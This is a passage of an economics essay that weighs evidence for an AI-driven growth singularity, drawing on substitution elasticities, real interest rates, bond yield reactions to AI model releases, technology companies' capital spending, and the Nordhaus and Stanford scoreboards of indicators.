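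The two meta-analyses disagree about why estimates of σ differ. Knoblach and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how researchers model technology, while Gechert and colleagues find that assumptions about technology make little difference on average. Nordhaus's regressions fit Knoblach and colleagues' explanation better, since his estimate falls from 1.08 to 0.66 when he changes only his assumption about technology. But both meta-analyses reject a σ of 1, and neither supports a higher value.

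In *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about Nordhaus's article, Hanson had already written that the best estimates of σ are below 1, and asked whether anyone could find a simple model of a singularity that fits the data better. The later research supports his reading over Nordhaus's view that the evidence is "ambiguous", at least for the kinds of capital that firms have used so far. Gechert and colleagues also found that estimates have been rising by about 0.004 a year, but at that pace they would take around 175 years to become consistent with a σ of 1.

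Machines can replace workers even when σ is below 1, because σ measures how firms respond to prices using the technology they have, whereas automation changes the technology. Oberfield and Raval calculate that biased technical change, which could include automation and offshoring, lowered labour's share of income in American manufacturing by 20 percentage points between 1970 and 2010. The effect accelerated after 2000, and changes in the relative cost of labour and capital offset only part of it.

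### Computers and software

Most of these estimates treat all capital alike, but Nordhaus's theory is about information capital. Sanjeev Dewan and Chung-ki Min estimated in 1997 that the elasticity between information capital and other inputs was slightly above 1, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from 1. Nordhaus calculated the elasticity himself from prices and spending. For example, if a type of capital gets 10% cheaper each year relative to other capital, the elasticity is about 0.6 if its share of the capital stock falls by 4% a year and about 1.4 if its share rises by 4% a year.

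For information processing equipment, he estimated 1.57 for 1929 to 2015, but 0.71 after 2000. His estimate for computers alone in those last fifteen years was 0.60. For software he estimated 1.25, and for research and development 1.93. As prices fell, software's share of the capital stock therefore grew and that of computers shrank.

These figures measure substitution between kinds of capital. If an office replaces its filing cabinets with a server, the estimated elasticity rises even though no machine has replaced a worker. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the σ in Nordhaus's model, which measures substitution between information capital and all other inputs, including labour.

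Evidence on AI is even narrower. Whitfill and Wu estimate only how easily computing power and researchers replace each other in AI research, and their two estimates, nearly zero and 2.6, do not settle the question even for that activity.

### What people buy when things get cheaper

Growth also depends on whether consumers' spending shifts towards or away from products that are getting cheaper. William Baumol argued in the 1960s that spending shifts towards industries with slow productivity growth, such as the performing arts, as they become relatively more expensive. This is Baumol's "cost disease", and Nordhaus calls the opposite case "growth euphoria".

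To find out which has happened, he used American data on up to 90 categories of consumer spending since 1929, and regressed the change in each category's share of spending on the change in its relative price. With all periods combined, a 10% fall in relative price was associated with a fall of about 1.9% in the category's share, so a category with 5% of spending would drop to about 4.9%. This implies an elasticity of about 0.8, which means people buy more of what gets cheaper, but not enough to keep its share of spending from falling.

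The pattern was strongest between 1948 and 1969. It reversed in 1990–2013, when cheaper categories gained a little, but the reversal could easily be chance. The regression also assumes that prices change because of technology, but a shift in tastes sometimes moves both prices and spending.

Nordhaus looked separately at six categories of information technology between 1990 and 2012. The relative price of information equipment fell by 21.1% a year, and its share of spending rose by 4.7% a year. Video equipment got 11.1% cheaper each year and lost share. Photographic equipment also got cheaper and lost share, perhaps because people started using their phones as cameras. Internet services gained share quickly, but much of the increase probably came from the spread of a new product that hardly anyone could buy in 1990.

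Nordhaus concludes that, overall, these shifts slow growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. So far, the demand side shows no sign of accelerating growth.

Even if demand had been elastic, the effect would have been small. Nordhaus gives the example of a sector whose prices fall 10% a year and whose share of spending rises from 2.0% to 2.6% over a decade. The sector's contribution to annual growth rises only from 0.20 to 0.26 percentage points. Demand alone cannot produce a singularity, however strongly people prefer the cheaper goods.

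### Do past estimates apply to AI?

An early reader of Nordhaus's article objected that machines have long been able to fly and do complex calculations without making people obsolete. Nordhaus replied that earlier technologies multiplied human work, whereas AI could replace human intelligence. Cutting an airliner's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, and cutting it to none makes output per pilot infinite. All the estimates of σ come from economies in which machines mostly helped people or took over parts of their jobs, so the estimates may be a poor guide to the effects of machines that do whole jobs.

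Oberfield and Raval's formula shows one way σ could change quickly. Suppose AI allows companies to run without employees, and these companies compete with ordinary ones, where capital accounts for a third of spending on capital and labour. With a plant σ of 0.4 and an ε of 3, as before, the industry σ passes 1 once the automated companies account for 15% of the industry's spending on capital and labour, even if ordinary companies become no better at replacing their workers. The low estimates for past decades therefore cannot rule out a σ above 1 in industries where fully automated companies become common.

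Such a change might also come with little warning. In Trammell and Korinek's robot example, an estimate of σ made the year before robots became cheaper than workers would have been accurate for that year, but a forecast based on it would have been badly wrong.

One counterargument is that bottlenecks limit the gains from automation. If pilots account for a tenth of an airline's costs, flying without them saves at most a tenth, because the airline still pays for mechanics, cabin crew and fuel. Nordhaus himself writes that a singularity would require AI to cover all human activities, including laying hands on patients, reading bedtime stories to children and choosing presidential candidates.

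The list of human tasks also keeps growing. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, innovation creates complex new tasks at which people have an advantage, while machines take over old ones. By the time AI can do the tasks of 2016, people may be doing others. Nordhaus answers that sufficiently intelligent machines would also take over the work of automation, and could automate tasks faster than new ones appear. He calls this highly speculative, and no estimate of σ from past data can test it.

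How much the remaining human work would limit growth depends partly on how readily consumers substitute one product for another. Customers can easily switch from a human accountant to an automated one, which is why σ can rise so fast within an industry. They are much less likely to buy more tax advice instead of seeing a nurse. If some industries used only machines and the others only people, σ for the whole economy would equal the elasticity of demand between their products. Nordhaus's combined figure for this elasticity is about 0.8, which is low enough that the industries using people would limit growth even if AI made everything else almost free.

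## Interest rates, share prices and corporate investment

Statistics on output, wages and capital describe what has already happened, but the price of a 30-year bond depends on what investors expect over the next 30 years, so it could change long before growth does. In most economic models, investors who expect growth to accelerate push up long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Share prices and corporate investment also depend on expectations.

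### How expected growth affects interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates. The Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, expresses this as an equation.

Suppose someone saves one more unit this year. She gives up the benefit of consuming it now and gets 1 + r units next year, where r is the real interest rate. If she has chosen her saving well, the loss equals the gain. In the standard formula, an extra unit is worth C^(−θ) to someone who already consumes C. With θ = 1, doubling her consumption halves the value of an extra unit, and with θ = 2 it cuts the value to a quarter. So θ measures how much people dislike consuming unequal amounts in different years. Setting the loss equal to the gain gives

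1 + r = (1 + impatience) × (1 + growth of consumption)^θ

or approximately

r = impatience + θ × growth of consumption

If impatience is 1% a year and θ is 1, growth of 2% means a real interest rate of 3%. Using the same values, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, calculate a real rate of 31% for growth of 30% a year, their threshold for transformative AI. Economists usually put θ somewhere between 0.5 and 5, so one more percentage point of growth could raise the real rate by half a point to five points.

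Extinction risk also raises interest rates. A 1% annual chance of human extinction has the same effect as discounting the future by an extra 1% a year, because nobody would be left to spend the savings. A high real rate therefore can't show whether investors expect rapid growth or extinction.

Uncertainty about growth lowers interest rates, because people save more in case things go badly. If growth is normally distributed, this effect subtracts half of θ² times the variance of growth from the real rate. With θ = 2, raising expected growth from 2% to 3% adds two percentage points to the real rate. If the standard deviation of growth also rises from 2% to 10%, that lowers the rate by 1.9 points, nearly cancelling the increase.

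A small chance of a huge acceleration has surprisingly little effect. Suppose growth is 2% a year for the next 20 years, and then either stays there or jumps to 20% for the following ten. With impatience of 1% and θ = 1, the 30-year real yield depends on the probability of the jump as follows:

| Probability of the jump | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 7.6% |
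| 100% | 9.0% |

The bond pays the same amount whether or not growth accelerates, but people value the money far more if it doesn't, so that outcome mostly determines the price. Even if an acceleration made output infinite, a 10% chance of it would add only 0.35 percentage points to the yield. Ordinary-looking bond yields are therefore good evidence that investors don't consider an acceleration nearly certain, but weak evidence that they consider it impossible.

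Chow and his co-authors also describe cases in which faster growth would not raise interest rates. If people care only about how much they consume compared with others, growth that enriches everyone equally leaves an extra dollar as valuable as before. The same happens if new products that people badly want keep appearing.

### Would real rates fall to zero?

Nordhaus expected real interest rates to fall to zero, although the return on capital rises in his own model. That return is capital's share of income times output per unit of capital, minus depreciation. If people save 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, then when the economy is growing at 5% and capital earns a third of income, a year's output is half the value of the capital stock and the return is about 12%. When growth reaches 20% and capital earns 80% of income, a year's output equals the value of the capital stock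 and the return is 75%.

That figure is extreme because Nordhaus fixes the saving rate, whereas people offered a 75% return would save much more. But if θ is 1, the Ramsey rule still gives a rate of about 21% at that point, far above zero.

The return does fall if σ is below 1, but growth then slows down instead of accelerating.

### Do real rates predict growth?

Earlier studies had found a weak or even negative link between real interest rates and growth. One reason is that over a few years rates can also affect growth, because a central bank that raises them to fight inflation slows the economy. Chow and colleagues therefore looked at rates over ten years or more.

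Another reason is that real rates are hard to measure. Most researchers estimate expected inflation from past inflation and subtract it from ordinary bond yields. In September 2023 that method would have put expected American inflation at about 3.7%, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. Chow and his co-authors instead used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries.

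In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real interest rates were followed by higher GDP growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. Across countries, real rates were also higher where forecasters expected more growth, and they tended to rise when forecasters became more optimistic. To get better evidence of causation, the three economists studied bursts of valuable patents, which raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates, and again found that rates rose.

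This is reasonable evidence that the Ramsey rule predicts the right direction for ordinary changes in growth, but it is much less informative about an acceleration. The British data, the longest of the four, start in 1985, so they don't cover even two separate 20-year periods. No country in the sample has grown at anything like 30% a year.

Real interest rates were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first presented the argument in a blog post in January 2023. The American 10-year real rate was 1.6%, and it had been below −1% in March 2022. In autumn 2021, the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a yield of −2.4%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors did not see a high probability of either explosive growth or extinction within the next 30 to 50 years, though investors could have been badly underestimating AI.

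An investor who thinks the market is wrong has a limited incentive to correct it. If she bets on rising interest rates and growth then accelerates sharply, she makes money when everyone is already rich. If AI kills everyone, she can't collect. She does better if other investors adopt her view well before either happens, but she can't know when they will.

### Real yields in late 2026

Real yields are much higher now. On 19 November 2026 the US Treasury sold 10-year inflation-protected bonds (TIPS) at a real yield of 2.903%, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026), an article on the German site aktiencheck.de. That was the highest yield at a 10-year TIPS auction since July 2002, and 0.47 percentage points higher than in July 2026. Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026) puts the 30-year real yield at 3.05% in mid-July, the highest since the Treasury reintroduced those bonds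 in 2010. They had yielded as much as 4.40% between 1998 and 2001.

With θ = 1, if investors saw about a 20% chance that growth would jump from 2% to 20% after five years, that alone would explain the whole rise in the 10-year real yield since the blog post, about 1.3 points. Yields are therefore compatible with some belief in acceleration, but they could be high for many other reasons.

Financial Express' *Why US Treasury yields are hitting levels not seen in decades* lists several reasons for the high yields. The war between the United States and Iran pushed oil above $107 a barrel, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September to fight inflation, and federal debt has passed $40 trillion. Investors also want extra compensation for tying up their money for decades. Yields are high abroad too. Robertson (2026) reports in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk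 for markets* that real yields across major economies in August were the highest in more than a decade.

TIPS yields may also overstate the real interest rate. At the November auction, the gap between ordinary and inflation-protected 10-year yields was 2.15 percentage points, although consumer prices had risen 3.8% over the year to October. Investors may expect inflation to fall quickly, or they may find TIPS less attractive than ordinary bonds, in which case part of the real yield compensates them for holding an unpopular asset. *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026) cites the view of the specialist site TIPSWatch that 2.15% is unrealistically low as a forecast of inflation.

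AI affects yields through borrowing as well as expected growth. Large technology companies compete with the government for the same savings, and they have issued nearly $280 billion of debt in 2026, according to Financial Express. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through growth expectations. If AI also accounted for a fifth of the 1.3-point rise since the blog post, the implied probability of the jump would be about 4% instead of 20%.

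### Bond yields around AI releases

Because many things move yields, a better test is to look at short periods when investors learn something about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to December 2025.

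Long-term yields *fell* around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline usually started 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models. Yields fell on both TIPS and ordinary Treasury bonds.

To test whether the declines in yields could be chance, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi picked random dates from the same years 5,000 times and measured how yields moved around them. Within 15 trading days of a release, yields fell more than chance would easily explain, with a p-value of 0.04 after correcting for testing many bonds at once. Within 30 days, the p-value was 0.13.

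They then used the forecasting site Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. Forecasters moved their median date for general AI closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases, with corrected p-values of 0.007 for the shorter period and 0.04 for the longer one.

The result does not depend on any single release. Leaving out two or three can make it statistically insignificant, although yields still fall. Since 16 of the 30 releases were in 2025, many of the periods overlap, so the method relies on the assumption that the effects of different releases can be added together.

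This study first appeared as *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025). The September 2025 version, which Andrews and Farboodi published under the present title, covered releases in 2023–24 and mostly interpreted the fall in yields as a sign that investors expected less growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. The new version still treats that interpretation as possible, but it is harder to believe that investors became more pessimistic about growth mainly when AI progress was faster than expected.

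#### Less growth, less disaster or more uncertainty

The size of the implied changes is also a problem for the original interpretation. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, with θ = 2, each release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the total reduction would be 1.47 points, which would take expected growth from 2%, for example, to about 0.5%.

If investors instead became less worried about disaster (or less hopeful of unlimited abundance, which affects bonds in the same way), the annual probability of such an outcome would have had to fall by 2.93 percentage points in total. It would therefore have started at 2.93% or more, which alone would add about as much to real yields, but the 10-year real yield at the end of 2022 was only 1.6%.

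Bond prices also provide direct evidence that fear of disaster can't be the whole explanation. If the world ends, ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS both become worthless, so a change in that risk should move their prices by the same percentage. But at long maturities, ordinary bonds gained more than TIPS.

Greater uncertainty about growth would lower yields, but it explains very little in Andrews and Farboodi's simple model. That model, though, assumes the uncertainty follows a bell curve, so it may miss the effect of a small chance of a drastic outcome. The investment firm PIMCO gives uncertainty more weight in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, which suggests that AI could lower real rates over the medium term because people save more as a precaution, even if it eventually raises growth.

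#### Who gets the gains

Faster growth can also coexist with lower interest rates if its benefits go mainly to shareholders. People who live on wages may then expect to become poorer and save in safe bonds. In a model by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. This result comes closest to a defence of Nordhaus's prediction, though it applies to safe bonds and not to the return on capital.

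If good news about AI makes shareholders richer, share prices should rise around the time of the releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear reaction in the S&P 500 or in the shares of Nvidia, which supplies chips to several of the laboratories. This result counts somewhat against Maresca's explanation for the fall in yields, although investors may have priced in the releases earlier.

#### Safer government debt

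*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, argues that faster growth makes American government debt safer. When growth slows, tax revenue falls a lot, but government spending falls by only about eight cents for each dollar of revenue lost. Most of the extra revenue from faster growth is therefore available to repay debt. The post estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of federal debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points (a later passage gives 1.01).

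The implied changes in growth are much more plausible here. If an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth lowers yields by 0.7 points, a 0.09-point fall in yields around a release requires only about 0.013 points of extra growth. Thirty such releases would add roughly 0.4 points to expected growth, which is optimistic but far from a singularity.

If default on American government debt had become less likely, insurance against it should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of credit default swaps, which provide that insurance. This isn't decisive, because Kung and his co-authors expect much of the effect to come from lower inflation and lower compensation for holding long-term bonds. But lower expected inflation can't explain why yields on TIPS fell.

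#### Open and closed models

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added models whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around the 24 closed releases and rose by roughly 0.1 points around the 23 open ones. Across all 47, the change was about zero.

Open and closed models use similar technology, so it is hard to attribute both movements to expectations about what AI can do. Investors might think open models spread the gains more widely, which would fit Maresca's account. Companies might also borrow more to run open models themselves. Or the release dates may happen to coincide with other news. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast closer and those that moved it further away.

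In one week of October 2026, bad news for AI seems to have lowered yields, which also points in the other direction from the closed releases. The technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 fell by 5.5% and 10-year Treasury yields fell by about 0.17 percentage points as investors worried about slowing revenue growth at Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Bond market's big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026). But investors often buy Treasury bonds when shares fall, whatever the reason.

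Yields may well respond to AI releases, but there are at least five possible explanations for this, and the results change sign with the choice of models. The response therefore doesn't show whether investors expect growth to accelerate.

### What share prices add

Chow and colleagues consider share prices harder to interpret than interest rates, although high share prices seem a more natural sign of optimism. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. Extinction risk lowers share prices, and the profits from AI may not go to the owners of today's companies.

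Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, nevertheless use share prices to estimate long-run growth. If dividends grow at a constant rate for ever,

dividend yield = required return − growth of dividends

In May 2026 the S&P 500's dividend yield was 1.06%. Jessica and Jonathan Wachter take the 30-year real yield of 2.7%, add 5 percentage points for the risk of owning shares, and round the required return to 8%. To provide that return, dividends would have to grow by about 7% a year after inflation, far faster than the economy has grown in living memory.

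This estimate is fragile. If investors demand an extra return of only 3 percentage points for risk, the same formula gives growth of 4.6%. The dividend yield also leaves out share buybacks, through which American companies return a lot of cash. Later in the paper, where interest rates respond to growth, the total value of future consumption is always the same multiple of current consumption, because higher growth and higher discount rates cancel out. If that were also true of shares, a high price could not be used to estimate growth.

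### What five companies' spending implies

Companies put their own money at risk when they build data centres, so their spending is also evidence of what they expect. The Wachters collected the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| Year | Capital spending ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 |
| 2023 | 150 |
| 2024 | 226 |
| 2025 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 |
| 2027 (the Wachters' estimate) | 1,090 |

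The forecast for 2026 equals 2.4% of American GDP, well above the roughly 1.5% that telecommunications investment reached at its peak in the late 1990s. (Some of the five companies' spending is abroad, so the comparison is approximate.)

To work out what would justify this, the Wachters assume that AI capital loses a quarter of its value each year. If the companies were only replacing worn-out capital in 2022, they owned 155/0.25 = $620 billion of it. Suppose AI then becomes m times as productive, so that they want m times as much capital. Over the four years 2024–2027 they have to pay for the expansion and for wear and tear, first on the old stock and then for three years on the larger one:

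620 × [(m − 1) + 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 × m] = 2,452

The right-hand side is their total spending in those years, in billions of dollars. Solving for m gives about 2.7. With a smaller jump in productivity, the investment would lose money.

#### From 2.7 times to GDP

The AI sector was only about 3% of the economy before the boom, so a 2.7-fold jump in its productivity adds just 5% to GDP by 2030. The Wachters then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030:

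| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030, in total | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the first row follows from the companies' spending. The Wachters chose the 50% because it represents maximum uncertainty, and that choice produces most of the growth in the other two rows. They call the last row "singularity", but 58% over seven years is less than 7% a year on top of ordinary growth, far below Nordhaus's 20%.

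Their optimistic forecast is for growth of about 7% a year in the very long run, with enormous uncertainty. They calculate that this would raise the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point and the extra return on shares by about three points. Heavy investment in AI is therefore consistent with unremarkable bond yields.

#### Are the companies investing rationally?

The factor of 2.7 measures what managers must believe if they are trying to make money, but it isn't evidence that they are right. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers turned out to need. If companies investing in AI overbuild in the same way, they will write off much of the capital, and the extra growth will not happen.

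The companies may also be overinvesting because they are racing one another. If the winner takes most of the market, each company may build as if it will win, and together they build more than the market can use. The Wachters therefore repeated the calculation for each company as though it expected to be the only survivor. The implied jump was 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. A race alone doesn't explain the spending, because each company still seems to expect a large improvement. But if only one or two survive, much of the capital will go to waste and GDP will grow by less.

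The estimate also depends heavily on spending that has not happened yet. Three quarters of the $2,452 billion is for 2026 and 2027, and none of the companies has published formal guidance for 2027. The same method gives a factor of about 2.0 if it uses only 2024–2026.

Higher prices are another problem. The Wachters treat dollars spent as real investment because general inflation is small compared with the growth in spending. But the prices of memory and AI chips have risen much more than general inflation. If a quarter of the spending reflects higher prices instead of more equipment, the factor falls to about 2.1.

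The calculation could also underestimate the jump in productivity that companies expect. The $155 billion spent in 2022 included warehouses and offices, so the companies started with less AI capital than the calculation assumes, and the true increase is larger. Managers may also invest less than their expectations would justify, either out of caution or to keep prices high.

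## Combined scoreboards from 2015 to 2026

The indicators give mixed results, so an overall verdict depends on how one combines them. Nordhaus made a tally in 2015 and a different one in 2017. In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched a more formal scoreboard that builds on his.

### Nordhaus's tallies

In 2015 Nordhaus counted seven tests, one of consumer demand and six of production. Five were negative. The two positive ones were capital's share of income and information capital's share of the capital stock. In the 2017 revision, he counted six tests, all of production. Three were negative, one was ambiguous, and he called the same two only weakly positive.

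The number of outright failures fell from five to three only because Nordhaus changed which tests he counted. Each of the four tests on both lists had the same result both times. He dropped capital prices and wages, both negative. He still reported the demand test, also negative, but no longer counted it. In 2015 he had written that a singularity could come from either demand or supply, but by 2017 he had concluded that only supply could produce one. He added the elasticity of substitution, σ, which was ambiguous, and a test for productivity growth hidden by mismeasurement, which was negative.

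Of the nine tests in the two lists, six are negative, one is ambiguous and two are positive. This count overstates the amount of separate evidence, because wage growth largely follows from productivity and capital's share, and capital prices are tied to the capital-output ratio. Of the two additions, one tests whether σ is above 1, which is a condition for acceleration in Nordhaus's model, and the other, for mismeasurement, only checks whether the productivity result is reliable. The remaining tests are for symptoms of acceleration, and two of the four symptoms in the 2017 list are present.

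The tests also differ in reliability. Nordhaus pointed out in 2015 that errors in price indices hardly affect capital's share of income or information capital's share of the capital stock, because both use current-dollar values. He thought these might be the most useful tests, and they are the two that came out positive. But the test of productivity growth, which comes closest to measuring acceleration directly, came out negative.

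#### How far away the positive tests put a singularity

Nordhaus's results table gives "100 years", plus or minus 20, for capital's share to reach the level at which growth takes off in his simulation. His text gives the year 2100, plus or minus 20, which was about 85 years away in 2015. The date in the text fits the trend he measured better. For information capital's share of the capital stock, he gives more than 100 years.

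The later date matters more because, in the model, information capital alone has to earn about 80% of national income. That requires capital to earn at least 80% of all income, and information capital to earn at least 80% of capital's income. "More than 100 years" may be somewhat too long, because computers have to earn more per dollar than buildings, so information capital could earn 80% of capital's income with less than 80% of the capital stock.

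#### The published version

The Stanford lab lists the 2021 article's six indicators, which match those of 2017. The article's introduction, reproduced in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), includes the "tentative conclusion" that the singularity is not near and the claim that the tests can provide early warning of one.

The file list in *Data and Code for* (Nordhaus, 2021), the spreadsheets accompanying the 2021 article, shows that he last modified the capital-stock file in June 2014 and the industry productivity file in August 2019. The article's capital tests therefore probably still use figures that end in 2012, a decade before ChatGPT was released.

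### The Transformation Tracker

The tracker is part of the AI Economic Indicators, a free platform that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched on 10 June 2026. The lab first named the tracker the Takeoff Tracker and defined its subject as explosive growth driven by AI. It later changed the name to the Transformation Tracker and widened the definition to any technology-driven change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. The 12 series and the grading rules stayed the same.

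The Stanford Digital Economy Lab keeps three of Nordhaus's six indicators: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of the capital stock. It leaves out σ because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret, and the capital-output ratio because theory doesn't clearly predict which way it should move. It also leaves out productivity growth that the national accounts miss, because nobody regularly publishes estimates. The lab hopes to add this later through GDP-B, its project to measure the benefits people get from goods, including free ones.

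The reasons for excluding these tests are reasonable, but the exclusions affect the score. In 2017, two of the three excluded tests were negative and the other was ambiguous, while two of the three remaining tests were positive. The lab's selection would therefore raise the pass rate in Nordhaus's own results from two in six to two in three. A higher pass rate on the tracker than on his list does not show that the economy has moved closer to acceleration.

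Nordhaus's three indicators account for five of the 12 series, because the lab measures information capital in three ways. The seven series the lab added are output growth, labour productivity growth, the 10-year real interest rate, two measures of capital's share along supply chains, growth in energy consumption, and growth in electricity generation.

#### Capital's share along supply chains

Capital's share for a single company can be misleading, because much of the work that goes into a product takes place at its suppliers. The lab therefore estimates how much of each dollar spent on a product ends up with owners of capital anywhere in the supply chain:

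capital's share for a product = capital income of the final producer per dollar of sales + sum of (spending on each input per dollar × capital's share for that input)

For example, suppose a company sells servers. Of each dollar of revenue, it pays 20 cents in wages, keeps 20 cents as capital income and spends 60 cents on chips. The chip maker buys nothing from others, and three quarters of its revenue goes to capital. Capital's share of the server's price is therefore 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 65%, although the server company divides its own income equally between capital and labour.

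If this share reached 100%, machines would make the product, its components and the machines that produce them, with no paid human work at any stage. Such a loop could start in one industry long before it affected national figures, so the lab tracks the share for electronics as well as the highest share in any sector.

#### Energy

Nordhaus was not very worried about energy, because computation has become much more efficient, but the lab still expects rapid growth to need a lot more energy. If output grew by 20% a year and the energy used per unit of output fell by 10% a year, total energy use would still rise by 8% a year. Electricity generation is the more relevant of the two series for AI, but electric cars, electric heating and hot summers can also raise it.

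### How the lab grades each series

The lab compares recent values with what would be likely if a series' trend had stopped in 2010. It first fits a straight line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how long departures from the line tend to last. For shares, it uses the logarithm of share/(1 − share), which has no upper or lower limit.

It then generates many artificial histories from the fitted model and fits a new line to each one, to allow for uncertainty about the original line. It takes the 2010 value from each new line and simulates the years after 2019 around that value. It then compares the latest one-year average of the real data with the simulated averages. A real average at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one from the 80th up to the 95th counts as mild evidence. An average at or below the 20th percentile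 counts as contradictory evidence, and one between the 20th and 80th is neutral.

Holding the trend flat from 2010 has a large effect on the grades. Suppose a share was 38% in 2010 and has risen by 0.4 percentage points a year, and the simulated values have a standard deviation of 2 points. The threshold for strong evidence is then 38 + 1.645 × 2 = 41.3%. The share passes that threshold in 2019 and reaches 44.4% in 2026, so it gets a strong grade even though its growth has never sped up. If the simulations continued the share's own trend instead, the share would equal their average.

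The lab chose to hold the trend flat because it considers a persistent rise to be evidence in itself. This is consistent with Nordhaus's model, in which capital's share climbs for decades before growth takes off. The method is also stricter with series that were falling, which have to recover to get a good grade. If the lab extended their falling trends to 2026, they could get a good grade just by levelling off.

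Growth rates have to rise more to score above neutral because they fluctuate so much. If the one-year average of productivity growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it has to exceed its 2010 trend value by about 1.3 points for a mild grade and by 2.5 points for a strong one. An increase from 1.5% to 2.5%, the size Furman expects, would be neutral. The method therefore tends to give high grades to shares that have risen slowly for a long time, and would miss a moderate improvement in growth.

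### The grades of July 2026

On 1 July 2026 the lab graded two series strong, four mild, six neutral and none contradictory. Its overall verdict was that there was no decisive evidence of transformation. The table compares these grades with Nordhaus's results:

| Indicator | Nordhaus, 2015 | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Negative | Negative | Neutral (both TFP and output per hour) |
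| Capital's share of income | Positive | Positive | Strong |
| Information capital's share | Positive | Positive | Strong for software and research as a share of assets; mild for information equipment's share of equipment and for software relative to research |
| Capital-output ratio | Negative | Negative | Excluded |
| Capital prices | Negative | Not counted | – |
| Wages | Negative | Not counted | – |
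| Consumer demand | Negative | Not counted | – |
| σ above 1 | – | Ambiguous | Excluded |
| Productivity growth missing from the statistics | – | Negative | Excluded |
| Output growth | – | – | Neutral |
| Real interest rate | – | – | Mild |
| Capital's share along supply chains | – | – | Neutral (both series) |
| Energy consumption | – | – | Neutral |
| Electricity generation | – | – | Mild |

The scoreboards broadly agree where they overlap. Income and investment have continued to shift towards capital and information, while productivity growth has not clearly risen. Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that AI was already raising productivity, but the lab he directs graded both productivity series neutral.

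The supply-chain measures weaken the case that the rise in capital's share reflects automation. Electronics is one of the first sectors to check for signs that machines are starting to build machines without people, and capital's share there was flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any sector was also below its peak from earlier this century.

A strong grade also doesn't show how close the economy is to a singularity. Capital and other non-labour income made up 47% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, far below the 80% in Nordhaus's simulation. His tally includes a rough date, which the lab's grades lack, but it doesn't allow for chance as they do.

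#### Changes since the launch

Only the real interest rate's grade changed between the launch and July, from neutral to mild, though the wording of the lab's assessment of it stayed the same. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's research note *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), revised on 10 August, still gives the May tally of two strong, three mild and seven without evidence. The lab intends to update the tracker monthly, but in late August it still showed the July grades.

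Newer data could change some of the grades. The 10-year real yield at the November Treasury auction was nearly half a percentage point higher than in July. This moves the interest rate closer to a strong grade, although the one-year average will respond slowly. Labour's share of nonfarm business output reached a record low in the third quarter, so capital's share probably keeps its strong grade.

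#### Young workers

The lab leaves early and more speculative signals out of the tracker but publishes employment data on a separate dashboard. The data cover 25,000 firms, with 4.6 million workers in the sample in November 2022. Since then, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, employment grew by 1.1% in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed.

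People aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of the sample, so machines could be displacing many of them without much effect on national figures. The cause is disputed. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms encouraged AI use. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain a decline in junior hiring.

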